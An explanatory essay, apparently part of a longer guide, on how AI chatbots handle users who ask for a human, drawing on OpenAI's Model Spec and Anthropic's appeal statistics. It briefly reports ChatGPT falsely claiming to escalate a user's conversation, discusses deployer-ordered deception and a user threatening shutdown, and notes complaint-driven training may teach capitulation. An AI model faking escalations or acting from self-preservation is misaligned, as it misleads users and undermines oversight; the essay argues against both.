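| To reach the deployer's staff | The staff, within their authority | Transfer the conversation, if it has a tool for that |
| A second look at a refusal or safety flag | The model's maker | Explain how to appeal or send feedback |
| To contest a decision the model only announced | The deployer's reviewers | Give the reasons it has, the deadline and the way to appeal |

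If the model confuses these requests, the user can miss out on a review. If the chatbot sends the refused borrower to general customer service, she may spend half an hour with someone who has no authority over loans. When a request is unclear, the model should ask what the user wants a person to look at.

### What OpenAI's published rules require

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Other rules are defaults that a deployer or user may change.

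By default, a model should be forthright about its capabilities and actions, and it may not tell even a white lie to make someone feel better. If it can't follow an instruction, it should say so. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

In one example in the 2025 text, a shop's assistant can't give refunds. The shop tells the assistant to keep its instructions private, but lets it share the rule that a member of staff in the store must approve any refund. When a customer asks the assistant whether it can give refunds, it should explain that rule so the customer knows where to go.

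However, a deployer can override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. In another example, a company tells its bot to deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as the right answer. By the same logic, a shop could apparently tell its assistant to deny that the shop has a phone line. OpenAI warns that some deception breaks its usage policies and that it may act against the deployer's account in response. Under a higher-ranking rule, models must also operate within the law. From January 2027, models used by the large businesses that California's AB 1609 covers should therefore disregard any instruction to hide the human channel the law requires.

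OpenAI gives deployers this freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That is plausible for shops, since an annoyed customer can buy elsewhere, but not for a benefits office, because a claimant can't take her claim to a competitor.

Deployers cannot change the rule that a model should try to prevent imminent harm. If a user reports that someone is hanging around outside the house at night and won't leave, the model should advise calling the emergency services. OpenAI considers it "overstepping" for the model to claim that it is contacting the police.

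OpenAI also requires a model to stop at once and alert a human if it takes an action that breaks the order of authority. These rules are a goal, since OpenAI acknowledges that the models it offers don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### How AI companies handle appeals against their own decisions

AI companies also make decisions about their users, and some of those are wrong. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms of service, or for being created in an unsupported location. According to Anthropic, a banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to its Safeguards team. Members of an organisation whose account is on hold can click a button to request a review. Someone who has received only a warning has to send an email. The company says replies are taking longer than usual because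 of a recent launch and a rise in email.

OpenAI asks users to appeal against a warning through a link in the email that announced it. People who have lost access without getting an email can use the chat in OpenAI's help centre.

Anthropic also publishes the number of appeals. The first row below comes from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the second from its report for the following six months, and the third from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

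| Period | Appeals against bans | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first of these periods and 11.4 million in the last. Appeals fell from about 5.1 to 3.5 per 100 bans, while the share that succeeded more than tripled. If every reversal corrected a mistaken ban from the same six months, at least 0.37% of bans were wrong in early 2026, up from at least 0.14% a year earlier. The figures don't show why a larger share of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous.

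Bans are well suited to appeals. For example, someone Anthropic banned for signing up from an unsupported country knows where they were at the time and may be able to prove it.

Human review of every contested refusal is harder to justify. Suppose 100 million people each get one refusal a month, 1% of them ask for a review, and each review takes three minutes. The reviews would take 50,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. Most of these users could find the answer elsewhere sooner. The model also tends to treat similar questions alike, so the company could find most of the same faults by checking a random sample of contested refusals. If the company checks only a sample, the model should tell users that their feedback may improve later versions but that nobody will reply. A ban deserves an individual review because it affects one person's access to everything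 in the account.

### Five duties for the model

OpenAI's rules cover honesty and danger fairly well, but the 2025 text has no specific rule for a user who asks for a human. Five duties would fill that gap:

- Tell the user truthfully whether they can reach a human, and how.
- Never pretend to have escalated a request.
- Offer help at most once before passing the user on.
- Pass on the user's own account fairly.
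- Treat the request neither as proof of an error nor as a sign of bad faith.

**Telling users about a human channel** costs the deployer money because more people will use it. Suppose a benefits office has two caseworkers who can take 60 calls a day between them. If its assistant mentions them in every conversation, 200 people may call, and a claimant facing eviction may have to wait behind people asking about opening hours. This is a good reason not to advertise the caseworkers constantly, but it doesn't justify denying that they exist. The model should mention them when someone asks for a person or when it can't help further. The office can manage demand openly by announcing the waiting time and taking urgent cases first.

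If the deployer's instructions don't cover whether there is a way to reach a human, the model should admit that it doesn't know and suggest looking for contact details on the organisation's website. Unlike OpenAI's honesty rule, this duty should hold even if the deployer instructs the model to lie, because a user can't easily discover the lie.

**The ban on pretend escalations** rules out what ChatGPT did when it falsely told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his conversation. But a model may not know whether an escalation worked, because its transfer tool may report success even if nobody is reading the queue. A careful model might then hedge so much that customers stop trusting a channel that works. It can avoid this by saying only that it has put the request in the queue, what the reference number is, and that it can't see when someone will read it. Some customers will find that less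 reassuring than a promise, but they will know to try another way if they hear nothing.

**Limiting the model to one offer of help** is probably the duty that takes the most staff time. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a person, and the assistant solves 300 of their problems after one offer, leaving 700 who still want a person. A second offer might solve another 100 problems, but 120 customers might give up, so the staff would handle 480. At ten minutes per customer, the second offer would save about 37 hours of staff time. Twenty of those hours come from people giving up, which is not a real saving. The other 17 are work that the limit adds, and they make the queue longer for everyone.

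The deployer can recover much of that time by letting the model put customers in the queue and then offer more help while they wait. Customers whose problems it solves can leave the queue, and the others keep their place. The model may still ask for details the staff need, such as an order number. It should skip even the first offer if it has already tried and failed to solve the problem.

On routine problems, offering once to help before transferring gives customers a good chance of a quick solution, and those who decline lose only a few seconds, though transferring everyone immediately would be simpler.

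A fair account of the user's case takes staff longer to read than a summary. Two extra minutes on each of the 700 transfers would add about 23 hours of reading. But a summary can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. In the packer's case, "scanner idle for 90 minutes" is true but omits that a supervisor had sent her to another floor. The model should put the user's main point first, in the user's own words, followed by a short summary that the user can correct before the model sends it. This also limits how much staff have to read if someone has pasted in ten pages of AI-written complaint.

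The model should be fair to the deployer too. If a courier tells the model that his brother used his account, it shouldn't hide this from the reviewer. OpenAI's rule against misleading users also applies to deployers. But the courier should be able to see that the summary includes his remark, and to explain it.

A request to escalate seems to be some evidence that a decision was wrong, because the lender's appealed refusals are wrong more often than its other refusals, even after AI tools make appeals easy. The model should therefore start a review when someone requests one, but it should not change its answer just because they asked. If it did, everyone who wanted a different answer would ask, as Schwartz argued about judges who reverse every decision that reaches them.

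Some people ask for a human in bad faith, and a deployer may worry that they will fill the queue if the model trusts them. The deployer can limit repeated requests without treating the first one as suspicious. OpenAI likewise tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

### Why persistence should win a review but not a refund

A model that follows these duties quickly agrees to a review when a user insists on one, but does not change the result just because the user insists. Asking is enough to meet the triggering standard, while the overturn standard depends on the facts of the case.

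Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. An unnecessary review takes some staff time, but an unjustified refund costs the shop money, and nobody can take back dangerous instructions once the model has given them.

Giving way on the result would also reward people for repeating themselves. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of granting an unjustified refund each time a customer asks. A customer who asks 20 times will get it with probability

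1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

When a request to escalate leads only to a review, asking 20 times has no advantage over asking once. If repeated requests could change the AI model's decision, someone with a weak claim and time to keep asking would often do better than someone with a similar claim who accepts the first answer.

Users shouldn't get unlimited reviews just by continuing to ask. Once someone with authority has considered the case, the model should ask whether the user has new evidence. If not, it should explain any further step, such as a complaint to a regulator or an outside dispute body, and stop sending the same case to the same staff.

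OpenAI tells its models not to let users argue them out of higher-ranking rules, even if a user claims that thousands of people will otherwise die. This protects a model from manipulation, but the model will also sometimes apply a rule badly even after a user has correctly explained the problem. Users should have a way to get a good argument to a person who can make an exception or change the rule, and they need it more when the model is firmer with them.

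### A refund outside the shop's policy

A customer wants to return an 80-euro jacket 40 days after ordering it, past the shop's 30-day limit. The assistant can't make exceptions, but staff can. It should tell her this and may offer one alternative it can authorize, such as a free repair. She declines, explains that the parcel came four weeks late, and asks for a person.

The assistant should now transfer her and put the late delivery at the top of its message to the staff. It shouldn't refund the money itself, however often she asks, or suggest that the staff are likely to agree. If the staff can't make exceptions either, it should tell her so before she waits in the queue. If she still wants to complain about the limit, it should let her.

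The shop might object that every customer with a late return will soon ask for an exception. If many of them have the same good reason, the shop can change the policy to count the 30 days from delivery. The assistant could then approve those refunds itself, and fewer customers would need a person to review their request.

### A wrongly flagged account

A history student pastes passages from extremist pamphlets into an AI model to analyse them for her thesis. She then gets an email warning that she may have broken the company's usage policy, and asks the model to withdraw the warning.

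The model didn't issue the warning and may have no record of it. It should explain this and direct her to the appeal link in the email. It shouldn't guess why the company flagged her or assure her the appeal will succeed. She may have a strong case, since OpenAI's rules allow models to discuss such material for historical analysis, but the flag could also concern something else in her account.

The model can help her write the appeal. Three or four sentences about the thesis, the passages and what she asked the model to do will help a reviewer more than several pages about her rights. OpenAI expects its models to write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one, so a company's model can also help someone dispute the company's decision.

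If the company bans her instead of warning her, she can no longer ask the model, so the ban notice has to include instructions for appealing. It also needs to give people who can't log in another way to appeal, because a form like Anthropic's is available only after logging in.

### A user in danger when no staff are on duty

A tenant tells a housing association's repairs assistant at two in the morning that her kitchen smells strongly of gas, and she asks to speak to a person, but the office doesn't open until eight.

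The assistant should immediately tell her to leave the flat and then call the gas emergency line or the emergency services. It should also tell her that no staff are available. In OpenAI's example of a gas leak, the model likewise suggests leaving at once and contacting the emergency services or the gas supplier. The duty to offer help once does not apply here, because she needs safety advice and a phone number, not an attempt to book a repair. If the housing association has given the assistant a tool for alerting an on-call engineer, the assistant should use it but still tell her to call, since the engineer may be asleep. Falsely telling her that help is on the way could be fatal if it leads her to wait indoors.

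This response fails people who can't make a call, such as someone hiding from a violent partner. They would be safer if the model could alert the police itself. But suppose an assistant has a million conversations a month, 20 of them with people in that position, and it wrongly detects an emergency in one of every 10,000 conversations. The police would get about 100 false alarms for at most 20 real ones. That may be acceptable, but a deployer should get the police's agreement and build a working connection before the model offers to alert them.

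OpenAI uses software to monitor conversations for policy violations, and after a human review the company may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A user can't rely on this for help, and a model shouldn't suggest that a review or report will happen.

### A user who threatens to escalate

A user asks for a mayor's personal mobile number. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse and offer the contact details of the mayor's office. The user replies that he will report the model to a regulator and have it shut down unless it gives him the number.

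The threat isn't evidence that the refusal was wrong, so the answer should stay the same. The model should tell him how to complain and offer the office's details again. It shouldn't try to talk him out of complaining, or be less helpful with his next question because of the threat. The prospect of a shutdown shouldn't affect its response either, since OpenAI forbids its models to pursue self-preservation.

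The model should treat new information differently from a threat. If the user explains that he meant the mobile number the mayor's office publishes for urgent enquiries, he is asking for public contact details, and the model can look them up. If he has no new information but thinks the privacy rule is too strict, his complaint should go to the company, which can change the rule.

If a company trains a model to reduce complaints, the model may learn to give in when users threaten to complain, even if its written rules forbid this. To prevent that, the company can have people check whether the model's answer was right before counting a complaint against it.
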